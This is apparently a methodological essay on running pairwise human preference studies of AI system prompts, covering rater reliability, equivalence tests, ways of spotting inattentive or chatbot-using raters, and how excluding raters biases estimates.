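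Having many raters per request helps when the team wants a reliable verdict on each request. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) had people score answers to 100 requests from 1 to 100. For written answers, the reliability of one person's score was 0.24, where 1 would mean no noise from differences between raters. Averaging the scores of about nine people raised it to 0.74. In the study of short stories, reliability averaged 0.08 for one reader and 0.33 for all seven. If single-rater reliability in the invented study is 0.10, averaging 12 raters' scores gives 0.57, and it would take 36 raters to reach 0.80. The team can therefore be more certain about the average over 100 requests than about whether the new prompt improved the carpet answer.

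Studies disagree on whether to spend a fixed rating budget on more items or on more ratings per item. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rankings were consistently more stable with one rating per document than with two ratings per document on half as many documents. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites a result by Dorner and Hardt that, under particular assumptions about binary comparisons, large enough budgets can favour more items. However, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that as many as 100 responses per item could make results more reproducible than fewer responses on more items.

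The likely explanation is that these studies measured different things. Some ways of scoring a model compare its answer with the majority label or the spread of human responses on each item, and both are hard to estimate from one or two people. Net preference is a simple average over judgments, so it doesn't require an accurate estimate for each item. With a fixed number of raters and judgments, more requests always reduce its variance if *r*<sub>2</sub> is above zero. The team still needs at least two people to judge some of the requests to estimate *r*<sub>2</sub>.

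### When a difference is not significant

After allowing for clustering, the invented study's lead isn't significant, but this doesn't show that the prompts are equally good. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about claims that shrinking a model leaves its performance unchanged, because a small enough evaluation can miss a difference of any size.

To show equivalence, the team needs a different test. It first chooses a margin, the largest difference it would consider unimportant. It then tests separately whether the data rule out a difference larger than the margin in each direction. If both tests succeed at the 5% level, the team can claim equivalence within that margin. Checking whether the whole 90% interval lies inside the margin gives the same result. The interval is 90% because each test allows a 5% error at one end.

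Suppose the team chose an equivalence margin of 5 points. The invented study's 90% interval, including the design effect, runs from 1.2 to 15.5 points. This extends past the margin, so the equivalence test fails. The study has shown neither a difference at the 5% level nor equivalence, and the team needs more data to decide.

*TextSeal* (2026) applies this equivalence test to a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in a model's word choices. Three people judged each of 6,000 pairs of answers with and without the watermark, and the majority decided the result. In Arabic, the watermarked answer won 201 of 1,000 pairs and the plain one won 181. The difference wasn't significant (*p* = 0.33), but its 90% interval reached 5.2 points, just beyond the 5-point margin, so the test didn't show equivalence. Across all five languages, the interval ran from −0.6 to 1.4 points, within the margin, so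 the test did show equivalence.

Using one majority result per pair removes the clustering of judgments on the same pair. But the calculation doesn't account for people who judged many pairs, so its intervals may be too narrow. All three people gave different judgments on 706 pairs, and the calculation counts these pairs as ties. At least one person named a winner in each of them, so they are poor evidence that people couldn't tell the outputs apart.

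A difference can also be detectable and still fall within the margin. In *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026), one system scored 0.115 points higher than another on a five-point scale, with a 90% interval of 0.002 to 0.229. The interval excludes zero but lies within the chosen margin of 0.25. The first system was probably better, but by an amount the researchers had decided was too small to matter.

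The result depends on the margin, so the choice of margin needs a reason. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) used 3 points on a 100-point scale, partly because this was about 0.2 standard deviations of the scores. That relates the margin to the spread of the scores, but it doesn't show that readers wouldn't care about a 3-point difference. For a system prompt, the team could base the margin on what switching would cost or save.

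Showing that two prompts are equivalent can take more data than showing that they differ. If the prompts are truly equal and raters tie a quarter of the time, you need about 3,250 independent judgments for a 90% chance of showing equivalence within 5 points. With the invented study's design effect, you need about 9,900.

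## Telling inattentive raters from raters who disagree

The calculations so far assume that raters read both outputs before giving each judgment. Suppose one rater in the invented study preferred the baseline in 16 of 20 judgments, although the group leaned towards the new prompt. If this rater was clicking without reading, the 20 answers carry no information about the prompts. If the rater sincerely prefers the baseline, the team should keep the answers, because its estimand covers all users, including those with unusual tastes.

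### Five kinds of rater

Raters can give puzzling answers for at least five reasons. In the carpet question, one output is a page long and the other is four sentences. A *non-reader* chooses without reading either output. A *skimmer* glances at the length, layout and opening words, and may pick the full page every time because it looks thorough. A rater with *no stable preference* reads both answers, finds it hard to choose between them and might choose differently tomorrow. A rater with an *unusual preference* reads both and consistently likes what most people reject, such as a long explanation of how tannins bind to wool. A fifth type of rater pastes both answers into a chatbot and reports its choice.

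Only raters who don't read the outputs are inattentive in the strict sense that their answers don't depend on the outputs. Skimmers are harder to classify because many real users skim too. Raters with no stable preference are doing the job properly, and their inconsistent answers are part of what the study measures.

Unusual preferences are common enough to take seriously. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) showed 15,000 people in five countries four replies to everyday requests, including replies chosen to reflect opposing values. People within each country varied widely in which values they favoured. But some of that spread would have appeared even if people had chosen at random. Each person saw about 14 requests that bore on the two values analysed, and the main analysis left out every choice of a standard reply. Americans picked the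 standard reply 61% of the time, which leaves only five or six choices per American.

The table lists eight ways to look for careless raters. None of them reliably catches a chatbot.

| Method | What it catches | Whom it can wrongly accuse |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed item, such as "choose the left-hand output here" | People who ignore the text on the page | People who read the outputs but skip the text around them |
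| Pair with an obvious winner | Non-readers and some skimmers | Careful people who slip, or who see merit in the "wrong" output |
| Repeated pair with the sides swapped | Random clicking, one-sided clicking, unstable preferences | Careful people who find the pair close |
| Identical pair | People who pick a side without reading | Readers who think the study expects a choice |
| Response time | People who had no time to read | Fast readers and people who know the subject |
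| Count of left and right clicks | People who keep pressing one button | Readers who have a run of chance |
| Written reason | Empty, copied or irrelevant answers | People who write little, or in a second language |
| Agreement with other raters | Random clicking | Anyone with an unusual preference |

### Questions with a known answer

A pair with an obvious winner is closer to the rating task than an instructed item, which tests whether someone reads instructions. For example, if the prompt asks how to clean a carpet, one output could explain how while the other gives a soup recipe. The team can also take these pairs from real data. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (2020), which collected judgments on how short texts relate to each other, tested workers on items where earlier annotators had all agreed. It blocked 1.3% of workers in one part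 of the project and 14.1% in the other two. The gap probably reflects the difficulty of the items as well as the workers' attention.

The number of mistakes a team allows matters as much as the questions. Suppose six of the invented study's 60 raters click at random among the three buttons, the other 54 read carefully but answer 5% of checks wrong, and everyone sees three extra pairs with an obvious winner as checks. Excluding raters after one mistake removes an average of 5.8 random clickers, but also 7.7 careful raters. Excluding raters after two mistakes removes an average of 4.4 random clickers and 0.4 careful raters.

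*You Are What You Annotate* (2023) describes a data set whose creators discarded all data from anyone who missed either of two control items. *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022) describes a more lenient rule. Each batch of 40 questions about tweets contained five checks: one instructed item, two repeated questions and two tweets with an obvious label. The researchers dropped batches with two or more failed checks, which made up 12% of the data.

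Careless raters can also pass attention checks by giving the same answer every time. In *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025), raters judged how harmful images were, and the checks were harmless images such as a photo of an Irish dog. Someone who always answered "not at all harmful" would pass every check, so the researchers separately flagged people who gave that answer more than 35 times in about 55. In a pairwise study, the obvious winner should appear on the left in some checks and on the right in others, so that raters who always pick the same side fail some of them.

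Rastogi and colleagues had a reviewer read each flagged rater's answers before deciding whether to exclude that person. The reviewer could excuse a "wrong" answer if the rater had chosen "unsure" or explained it in a comment. This protects careful raters with unusual opinions, but it gives the reviewer discretion, so in a preference study the reviewer shouldn't know which condition each judgment favoured.

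### Repeated pairs, identical pairs and one-sided clicking

Repeating a pair later with the sides swapped helps distinguish raters who have an unusual preference from raters who have no stable one. Someone who prefers the long carpet answer will choose it both times. Someone who always clicks left will contradict themselves every time, and someone who clicks at random among three buttons will repeat their verdict a third of the time.

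Even careful raters change their minds about close pairs. If a rater would choose the new output 70% of the time and the baseline 30%, they will make the same choice twice in only 58% of repeats (0.7² + 0.3²). The team should therefore repeat pairs on which most other raters agree. A rater who sides with the minority both times probably does disagree with the others.

Choosing a winner between identical outputs is weaker evidence of inattention, because people who are trying may still choose one, as in Kim and colleagues' taste tests. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) recounts an older experiment in which the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson laid out four identical pairs of stockings. People chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but nobody mentioned position, and they explained their choice by differences that didn't exist.

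Counting clicks on each side requires no extra questions. In the invented study, the left output won 510 decisive judgments and the right output won 390. Six raters who clicked left in all 20 of their judgments would account for the entire gap of 120. So would a slight lean to the left shared by all 60 raters, if it moved one judgment per rater from right to left. Counting each rater's clicks separately can distinguish these explanations.

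Even those counts need a high threshold. If every rater makes 15 decisive judgments and has the same 56.7% chance of choosing the left, about one of the 60 will choose it 13 or more times by luck. Choosing it all 15 times would be much more suspicious, since that would happen by luck in only about one study in 80.

### Time limits and warnings

A very short response time can show that a rater didn't read everything, but a long one may only mean that they left the page open. Feng and colleagues excluded judgments that took under ten seconds from their main analysis, which removed 18 ratings. The median time was 127 seconds. Ten seconds is hardly enough to answer the five questions about each pair, let alone read two medical answers, so the rule is unlikely to have excluded anyone who was reading, but it would have missed someone who skimmed for 20 seconds.

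The same limit would be far too strict for shorter texts. In the project on short texts described above, the median time per item was between 10 and 13 seconds, so a ten-second minimum could have discarded nearly half the answers in one part. *You Are What You Annotate* describes another rule, which adapts to the task by discarding anyone who finishes in less than half the median time. With Feng and colleagues' median, the limit would be about 64 seconds. The rule still assumes that the typical person is reading, which may be false on a poor recruitment platform.

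A fixed time threshold works badly when the requests vary. In the invented study, a rater can compare "Canberra" with "It's Canberra" in three seconds, but a page about carpets takes over a minute to read. The team could instead check whether each rater takes longer on longer pairs, since even fast readers do and someone who isn't reading has no reason to.

A team can also warn people before excluding them. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* describes how HUMAINE used a language model to flag one-word, repetitive or disconnected messages and give people feedback as they chatted. Three warnings led to removal, which affected less than 1.6% of the sample. This low rate is weak evidence that people judged carefully, because the system monitored what they typed to the two models. Someone could chat attentively and then click through the preference questions without thinking.

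The interface in *PrivacyAlign* (2026) warns raters who spend under 90 seconds on an item, or who declare a tie after marking different faults in the two outputs. Raters can dismiss the warning, so someone with a good reason for an odd answer can keep it. The project also capped each person at six items. This limits how much a careless rater can affect the data, but it makes careless raters harder to identify because each gives so few answers.

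### Reasons for choices that people didn't make

Asking raters to explain their choices seems a good way to check that they were paying attention. Wu tested how far people's explanations depend on the choice they actually made. Fifty people recruited through Prolific each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers. After some choices, a new page showed only the selected answer and asked for a reason. Four times per person, Wu secretly showed the rejected answer instead, under a heading that said the person had selected it.

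Each of the 50 participants had four of their chosen answers swapped for the ones they had rejected. They didn't object to 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 people let all four pass. One participant had chosen an answer about why Lucifer is called the morning star, which mentioned the planet Venus. When the page showed the rejected answer instead, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, the participant praised its "specific and accurate information". The reasons participants wrote after unnoticed swaps were as long as those they wrote for their real choices, and took as long to write.

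The 91% figure probably overstates how many swaps people missed. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the written reason said that the answer on the page was the wrong one, and a paid participant might prefer not to complain about what looks like a software fault. Some reasons matched the answer the person had originally chosen, and 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps. Nine people who had never objected described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. The pairs were also hard to judge. Participants agreed with the data set's existing labels only 56% of the time, so many may not have cared much which answer won. People would probably notice more swaps if one answer were much better than the other.

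Even so, a detailed reason is poor evidence that someone read both outputs before choosing. Wu's participants could write a plausible reason from the text in front of them. Reasons are more useful for identifying people who made no effort, such as someone who writes "good" 20 times or praises a wine recommendation when the answer was about carpets. The team could learn more by hiding both outputs and then asking what was wrong with the rejected one, since a rater who never read it would have to guess. This would also penalise people with poor memories, so the team should treat it as one sign among several.

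The experiment doesn't show that the original choices were careless. Someone can read two answers properly, choose one for a sensible reason and still fail to notice the swap a second later. Excluding everyone who missed a swap would have removed most of Wu's participants.

### Agreement with other raters

A rater who agrees with others less often than most may be clicking at random or may have unusual preferences. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) concludes that votes from people who don't care are often indistinguishable from the arbitrary votes people cast when two answers are hard to separate. It suggests comparing how each user ranks the models, since a whole ranking that looks random is more suspicious than one odd vote.

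Checking each rater's ranking against everyone else's barely helps to identify inattentive raters when there are only two prompts, because the ranking reduces to how often the rater chose the new one. In 15 decisive judgments, a typical rater in the invented study would choose the new prompt's output 8.3 times on average, and someone clicking at random would choose it 7.5 times. Either count typically varies by about two through chance alone, which is more than the difference between them. Agreement is more useful on individual requests where nearly everyone else chose the same output, because those requests resemble pairs with an obvious winner.

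Excluding raters for low agreement is circular when agreement is also what the study measures. In a separate experiment, Harfi and colleagues had people score replies to test whether a model judge agreed with humans. They had decided in advance to exclude anyone whose scores agreed with the judge little better than chance, which removed one person. The agreement statistic rose only from 0.48 to 0.50, and the researchers reported both figures, but the rule could only raise measured agreement. Similarly, excluding raters for preferring the baseline would bias a comparison of prompts against the baseline.

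A team can remove disagreement by dropping items as well as people. *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (2025), a study in which people scored explanations, removed those whose scores varied widely, leaving 718 on which opinions were "reasonably consistent". That may suit a project that needs clean training labels, but in a preference study it would delete the requests on which users disagree. *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* also excluded people who gave every explanation the same score. The pairwise equivalent, excluding people who declare many ties, would exclude older people more often, since they declared more ties in HUMAINE.

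### Raters who use a chatbot

A rater who hands the task to a chatbot can pass every test above. For *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built a software agent that completes online surveys with no human involved. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention-check trials, so passing a check no longer proves that a person answered. The experiment doesn't measure how many survey answers come from such agents, and Westwood says nobody has a precise figure.

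Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, measured how often people consult a chatbot during a study. They matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 people who used it at least weekly with their Prolific records. ChatGPT had contributed to 1% of 712,930 submissions, and the rate hadn't risen detectably in more than three years. About 68% of the workers had used it for at least one submission, but 5% of them accounted for 64% of the affected submissions.

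Westwood shows what software can do, and Sehgal and colleagues show what workers mostly did, so the results don't conflict. A team needs the first finding to decide which checks to trust and the second to estimate how much of its data is likely to be affected. If the invented study's 60 raters behaved like Sehgal and colleagues' workers, there would be about a 45% chance that at least one used ChatGPT, but the expected number would be only 0.6. Many raters who used it would have done so for only part of the task, since 40% of affected submissions involved a single exchange with the chatbot.

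The 1% figure could be too low, because more than three-quarters of the workers also used other AI services, which the researchers couldn't see. It could also be too high for Prolific as a whole, because everyone they observed was a regular ChatGPT user. It doesn't apply to every platform. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same five-minute survey on Prolific and Amazon's Mechanical Turk, with the same entry requirements. They suspected AI use by 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk. With about 50 people on each, the Prolific figure could plausibly be from 2% to 19%, but sampling error can't explain the gap between the platforms. At those rates, the invented study would have about five chatbot users on Prolific and 50 on Mechanical Turk.

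Some workers use AI even on questions that only need a click, though fewer may be tempted to than in a survey that asks for written answers, like Xu and Malkin's. In Sehgal and colleagues' data, 53% of the affected submissions involved choices, ratings or other fixed answers, which Prolific's optional AI detector doesn't examine. Workers also had little to lose, since researchers paid in all 60 cases where the instructions clearly banned AI and a payment decision had been made.

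Speed is a poor way to identify raters who use AI. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from crowdworkers. Of those 100, 44 had noticed AI-written answers, and 28 of the 44 named unusually fast completion as a sign. But suspected AI users in Xu and Malkin's study took a median of 607 seconds, against 372 for everyone else. The difference could be due to chance, but it doesn't support the idea that AI users are faster.

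Copying and pasting is a better sign of AI use, although nearly a third of Xu and Malkin's participants did it at least once when the survey allowed it. Xu and Malkin therefore looked for people who copied a passage of the survey and pasted in text from elsewhere, or who pasted into every written answer. This check could still wrongly flag someone who drafts answers in another program. Counting how often people switched browser tabs produced many false alarms and missed many suspected AI users. Despite this uncertainty, 17 of the 44 researchers in Velutharambath and colleagues' survey had rejected submissions they believed were AI-written.

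The suspected chatbot users also did worse on a multiple-choice comprehension question (67% correct, against 91% for the others), even though every chatbot Xu and Malkin tried answered it correctly. They think some people used a chatbot for the written answers and clicked carelessly through the rest. In a preference study, such a person would choose at random but still submit an excellent written reason.

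Raters who let a chatbot choose for them cause a different problem, because its choices reflect its own preferences. When Feng and colleagues gave three language models the same task as their physicians, the models' judgments generally showed larger gaps between systems than the physicians' did, and GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers. Raters who rely on chatbots could therefore skew a result in one direction, and collecting more judgments from them wouldn't correct it.

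### The rater who took 20 seconds

The fast rater in Harfi and colleagues' comparison of replies with and without a rubric is hard to classify. Most of the others strongly favoured the rubric replies, but this person chose them in only 4 of 20 pairs, at a median of 20 seconds per pair. The researchers had preregistered a second analysis that excluded anyone whose median was under 60 seconds. It removed only this rater and raised the rubric replies' share from 79.9% to 89.5%.

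Spending only 20 seconds on an item suggests carelessness. For each item, the rater had to read a conversation and two replies, write a sentence explaining their choice, and state their confidence. At a typical reading speed of 240 words a minute, a rater could read about 80 words in 20 seconds, with no time left for writing.

But something about the replies probably influenced this person's choices. Because the sides were randomised, someone who clicked at random, or always on the left, would have chosen the rubric reply about ten times, and four times or fewer in only about one case in 170.

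Skimming would explain both the rater's speed and the pattern of choices. Many baseline replies just wished the user well, so a rater who glanced at each pair and picked the shorter reply could have chosen the baseline most of the time. But a rater who dislikes unrequested advice could also spot it in the rubric replies within seconds and sincerely reject it. The rater may also have misunderstood the question. The rater is less likely to have used a chatbot, since it would probably have followed the question's wording, which favoured the rubric reply.

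Two checks need no new data, because the software assigned the sides and collected a reason for every choice. If nearly all the clicks were on one side, the preference for the baseline was probably a coincidence. If the reasons were repeatedly objections to specific suggestions in the rubric replies, disagreement would be more likely, although Wu's experiment is a warning against relying on the reasons alone.

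A better test would be to ask the rater to judge the same 20 pairs again a week later with the sides swapped, along with a few pairs that have an obvious winner unrelated to proactive advice. Someone choosing at random would repeat 15 or more choices only about one time in 50. A rater who skims and chooses by length might repeat them all, so the test also needs pairs in which the reply with unrequested advice is shorter. If the rater still rejected the advice and chose the obvious winners, the team should treat the answers as disagreement, however quickly the rater gave them. If the rater switched to the shorter replies with advice, they were choosing by length. Harfi and colleagues kept the rater in their main result, which is the cautious choice while the question remains open.

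## What excluding raters does to the estimate

Leaving out the fast rater in Harfi and colleagues' study raised the rubric replies' share of decisive judgments by almost ten percentage points. Removing 20 random judgments would have raised it by only about five. The rest of the increase came from this rater's lean towards the baseline. Excluding a rater can therefore remove an opinion as well as noise, and so change whose preferences the study measures.

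### How careless judgments dilute a preference

Suppose that a share *e* of all judgments comes from people who ignore the outputs. Net preference is an average over judgments, so

observed net preference = (1 − *e*) × attentive net preference + *e* × careless net preference.

If each condition appears equally often on each side of the screen, people who ignore the outputs can favour one condition only by luck. The last term then averages zero, which leaves

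observed net preference = (1 − *e*) × attentive net preference.

If *e* is 10% in the invented study, the net preference among attentive raters is 8.3/0.9, or 9.3 points. The table shows the results of removing 120 careless judgments under three assumptions about how careless raters click.

| Careless habit (invented study) | Careless wins, losses, ties | Attentive wins, losses, ties | Attentive net preference | Attentive decisive win rate |
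|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks at random | 40, 40, 40 | 460, 360, 260 | 9.3 points | 56.1% |
| Always clicks left | 60, 60, 0 | 440, 340, 300 | 9.3 points | 56.4% |
| Always clicks "tie" | 0, 0, 120 | 500, 400, 180 | 9.3 points | 55.6% |

How often careless raters choose a tie doesn't affect net preference, but it does affect the decisive win rate. Careless wins and losses pull that rate towards 50%, while careless ties are excluded from it. A team that knows *e* can correct its net preference, but to correct the decisive win rate it also needs to know how many careless judgments were not ties.

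Excluding every careless rater and no attentive ones adds little certainty. It multiplies the estimate by 1/(1 − *e*), but the smaller sample multiplies the standard error by about 1/√(1 − *e*), so *z* also grows by a factor of about 1/√(1 − *e*). The increase is about 5% when *e* is 10% and 41% when *e* is 50%. This formula holds if careless and attentive judgments vary about equally. In the invented study, *z* would rise from 3.35 to 3.51 if the careless raters clicked at random and to 3.60 if they always clicked left, but it would stay at 3.35 if they always clicked "tie".

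The gain is smaller still after allowing for clustering, because excluding careless raters adds no requests or attentive raters. With the correlations assumed earlier, removing six random clickers would raise *z* from 1.92 to about 1.95. Exclusion matters on a platform where half the judgments are careless, but a team that expects only a tenth to be careless would gain more by adding requests.

Nakamura and Imai (2026), in *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks*, derive the same formula for survey experiments. The effect among attentive people equals the effect in the whole sample divided by the share who are attentive, if the treatment has no average effect on everyone else. They reanalysed an experiment in which 376 people read an article about a planned Ku Klux Klan rally that emphasised either public safety or free speech. The safety version reduced support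 for allowing the rally by 35.9 percentage points in the whole sample and, by their estimate, 47.9 points among attentive people, which implies that about three-quarters of the sample was attentive. The 95% interval also widened, from 27–45 points to 34–62, so the larger estimate is not stronger evidence that an effect exists.

### Do careless answers carry no preference?

The usual argument for excluding people who fail an attention check has three premises: careless answers contain no information about preference, the check identifies the people who give them, and failing the check is unrelated to what a person would prefer. If all three are true, exclusion removes the dilution caused by careless answers and has no other effect on the expected estimate.

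People who fail attention checks have often read at least some of the material. In *Do Attention Checks Work in Removing Thoughtless Responding?* (2025), Lundmark, Krosnick and colleagues examined 66 runs of psychology experiments with 194,433 participants, 40% of whom failed an attention check. The average effect was 0.05 for everyone, 0.06 for those who passed and 0.02 for those who failed. Among those who failed, 22 of the 66 effects were significant in the expected direction and five were significant in the opposite direction.

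The failure rate is therefore a poor estimate of *e*. Dividing 0.05 by 0.6, the share of raters who passed, gives 0.083, compared with the 0.06 found among those raters. Some inattentive raters presumably passed, so 0.06 may be a little low, but the gap is large.

The same problem may affect the corrected estimate for the rally experiment. That estimate is 47.9 points, but the effect among people who passed all four checks was 39.7. Nakamura and Imai suggest that some inattentive people passed all four. Alternatively, the people their method classes as inattentive may have responded to the article. If the true effect among attentive people is 39.7 points, an effect of roughly 25 points in the remaining quarter of the sample would account for the overall result. The sample of 376 people is too small to determine which explanation is right.

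Careless answers can also favour one prompt over the other. *Careless Responding* argues that keeping careless people in psychological studies frequently creates false findings or inflates real ones, contrary to the common belief that they only add noise. In a comparison of prompts, the obvious danger is length, which a rater can see without reading. Suppose that the new prompt always produces the longer output, and that 120 of the invented study's judgments came from people who clicked on whichever output looked longer. All 120 would be wins for the new prompt. The attentive raters would then have preferred the baseline by 400 judgments to 380, and the new prompt's 8.3-point lead would come entirely from people who hadn't read the outputs. Randomising the sides wouldn't prevent this, because the new prompt's output would be longer on either side.

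### Does the check find the right people?

In the earlier example of three attention checks, six random clickers and 54 careful raters, neither exclusion rule removed all the random clickers while keeping all the careful raters. The next table shows how each rule would affect the estimate on average, before allowing for clustering.

| Rule (invented study) | Raters kept | Net preference | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|
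| Keep everyone | 60 | 8.3 points | 3.35 |
| Exclude after two mistakes | 55.2 | 9.0 points | 3.45 |
| Exclude after one mistake | 46.5 | 9.2 points | 3.24 |
| Exclude exactly the six clickers | 54 | 9.3 points | 3.51 |

The stricter rule gets closer to the attentive net preference, but it discards so many careful raters that the result is less certain than if the team had kept everyone. Something similar seems to have happened in the experiments that Lundmark and colleagues collected. The average effect would have had to grow by about 29% to make up for losing 40% of the participants, but on their rounded figures it grew by about 20%. Exclusion also changed few conclusions: 57 effects were significant before it and 57 after, with two gained and two lost.

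Requiring a perfect score can seriously overstate how many people were careless. Nakamura and Imai also reanalysed an experiment that taught people to recognise false news, then asked them three questions about the lesson. Only 65.6% answered all three correctly at the first attempt, but they estimate that 83.6% had absorbed the lesson. An analysis that divides by 65.6% instead of 83.6% makes the lesson look more effective than it was.

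Some inattentive people get past every screen. In *Surviving the screens*, Blatte and Schaffner (2026) studied a large American political survey after the polling firm YouGov had removed people who rushed, skipped too many questions or typed nonsense. Depending on the year, 4% to 6% of the remaining people contradicted themselves, for example by supporting both abortion as a matter of choice and a ban on it in all circumstances. Only about 2% contradicted themselves on both of the topics tested, which suggests that many people's attention lapses for only part of a survey. The researchers estimate that these questions catch 44% to 75% of the inattentive people who remain after screening. Those remaining inattentive people hardly affected estimates from large samples.

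Excluding people who fail a check barely changes the estimates when very few fail. *Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation* (2026) describes a study in which people chose repeatedly between imaginary candidates. In that study, 1.3% failed a simple check, and the estimates with and without them correlated at 0.999.

### Is failing unrelated to preference?

Excluding inattentive people can distort the result even when a check identifies them correctly, if their preferences would have differed from those of the people who remain. Rettig and Blom (2024) found that attention to survey questions varied with age, gender, education, survey experience and device, and warn that removing inattentive people is likely to leave a biased sample. Studies reviewed by Blatte and Schaffner found that young, male, Black and less educated people in the United States failed attention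 checks more often.

*Standard experimental paradigm designs and data exclusion practices in cognitive psychology* compares 33 people excluded for failing attention checks with 919 who passed every criterion. The two groups differed significantly on eight of ten questionnaires, including those on anxiety, impulsivity and self-control. Part of that difference may be an artefact, since people who fill in questionnaires carelessly get odd scores whatever their personalities. But impulsive people are also more likely to miss a check, so some of the difference is probably real.

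For example, suppose that all 60 raters in the invented study read carefully. The 45 who use computers have a net preference of 20 points for the new prompt, and the 15 who use phones have a net preference of 26.7 points for the baseline, perhaps because the new prompt's long answers are awkward to scroll through. The overall net preference is still 8.3 points for the new prompt. Now suppose that part of the attention check is cut off on small screens, so six phone users fail it. Excluding them raises the net preference to 12.2 points.

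In the earlier example, excluding six raters moved the estimate from 8.3 to 9.3 points and made it more accurate, but here it moves the estimate further and makes it wrong. To distinguish the two cases, the team can check the excluded raters' net preference, which should be near zero for random clickers but would be −26.7 points for these six phone users. The standard error for 120 judgments is about 8 points before accounting for clustering, so a gap that wide would usually be visible, but a gap of 10 points could easily go unnoticed.

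Mathur's (2025) preprint, *On the Statistical Analysis of Studies With Attention Checks*, sets out when simple exclusion is valid. It defines the target as the effect the study would have found if something had also prevented inattention. In a randomised experiment, exclusion can miss this target if the outcome affects attention, or if some other variable affects both. The outcome would affect attention if, for example, a rater who disliked every output stopped reading. In the phone example, the device affects both attention and the outcome. Mathur thinks many studies are likely to contain variables that affect both.

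Mathur proposes adjusting for those variables. The team could calculate the net preference separately for computers and phones after the exclusion, then weight the results by their original shares of 75% and 25%. This gives 0.75 × 20 − 0.25 × 26.7, or 8.3 points again. The adjustment works only if the phone users who failed have the same preferences as those who passed, and only for variables the team has recorded. Nakamura and Imai add that the method assumes the check identifies attentive people accurately, which their own examples make doubtful.

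### What changes when every rater sees both conditions

Much of the literature warning against exclusions concerns experiments in which each person sees only one condition. *A Note on Dropping Experimental Subjects who Fail a Manipulation Check* (Aronow, Baron and Pinson, 2019) shows that dropping people after they have seen their condition can bias the comparison, because the condition may affect who fails. Randomisation then no longer makes the groups comparable, because different kinds of people remain in each.

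Excluding people who fail a check can bias the estimate even when the treated and untreated groups fail at the same rate. In an example adapted from their proof, a treatment has no effect on anyone's score. A third of people score 1 and pass the check only if they receive the treatment. Another third score 0 and pass only if they don't receive it. The rest score 0 and always pass. One-third of each group fails, but among those who pass, the average score is one half in the treated group and zero in the untreated group.

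Aronow and colleagues found signs of the same problem in a real experiment. They repeated a study of American attitudes to a nuclear strike, with 2,733 people, and kept everyone who failed the check. The failure rates were similar in two versions of the scenario, at 6.4% and 7.5%, but women made up 24.9% of those who failed in one version and 63.7% in the other.

A pairwise preference study avoids this particular bias because each judgment compares both conditions. Excluding a rater or a whole request removes the same judgments from both sides of the comparison, so it cannot unbalance them.

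The study still measures the preferences of the raters who remain, as in the phone example. Aronow and colleagues accept a change of population when people fail a check that comes before the treatment, because the result is still a valid effect for the kind of person who passes. This is less reassuring for a team whose estimand covers all users, since the people who pass may differ from the users who will receive the new prompt.

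Excluding single judgments is riskier than excluding raters, because the outputs can affect which judgments an exclusion rule removes. *Moral echoes*, a study of how people respond to music, gave each participant moral, immoral and neutral descriptions and dropped any condition in which the person failed a question about the description. This removed 68 of 1,200 conditions, of which 45 were immoral, 17 neutral and six moral. Differences between people can't explain the imbalance, because each participant saw all three kinds. The question about the immoral descriptions may have been harder.

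Excluding judgments from a pairwise study removes the same number from both conditions, but it can remove more wins than losses. Suppose raters in the invented study made 60 judgments in under ten seconds, mostly on requests where the baseline had obviously misread the question, and the new prompt won 50 of them and lost ten. A ten-second minimum would remove all 60, including the clearest evidence in the new prompt's favour. That would leave 450 wins, 390 losses and 300 ties, and the net preference would fall from 8.3 to 5.3 points. It is safer to assess each rater's response times across all 20 judgments and then keep or drop all of them.

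### Filtering raters by agreement

The most dangerous reason to exclude raters is that they disagree with other people. Suppose ten raters all read carefully. Six choose output B over output A 80% of the time, and the other four choose it 20% of the time. Overall, B wins 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 20% = 56% of the time. If the team drops the raters who usually choose against the overall winner, only the first six remain, and B's win rate rises to 80%.

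The filter makes a divided group of raters look nearly unanimous. It is also a poor test of attention. Someone who flips a coin picks B half the time, so a rule that requires 40% agreement would keep them and remove all four careful dissenters.

Filtering people by their own consistency can also shift results, even though it seems to avoid the circularity of comparing them with one another. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found this in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, a paper about training models on human feedback. One person in their data rated the same exchange, a "Hello" and a routine greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

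Ghafouri and colleagues' main test of filtering used *PluriHarms* (2026), a data set in which 100 people scored requests to an AI system from 0 to 100 for harmfulness. It covers only English and annotators in the United States, and the people rated the requests themselves, not pairs of outputs. The researchers grouped the requests by theme, such as self-harm or privacy. They then compared how much each person's scores varied within a theme with how much they varied within random sets of that person's scores. People in the more consistent half gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average. Removing the inconsistent people changed the majority label, harmful or not, on 18.6% of requests.

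According to an appendix, the test was a simulation that drew five people at a time. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the consistent half changed the majority label on 17 requests, and drawing only from the inconsistent half changed it on 11. Labels near the dividing line will flip whenever any five people replace another five, so these counts should be compared with how many labels would change if the team kept a random half. The 13-point gap is better evidence than these label changes that the filter removed raters with a particular outlook along with some noise.

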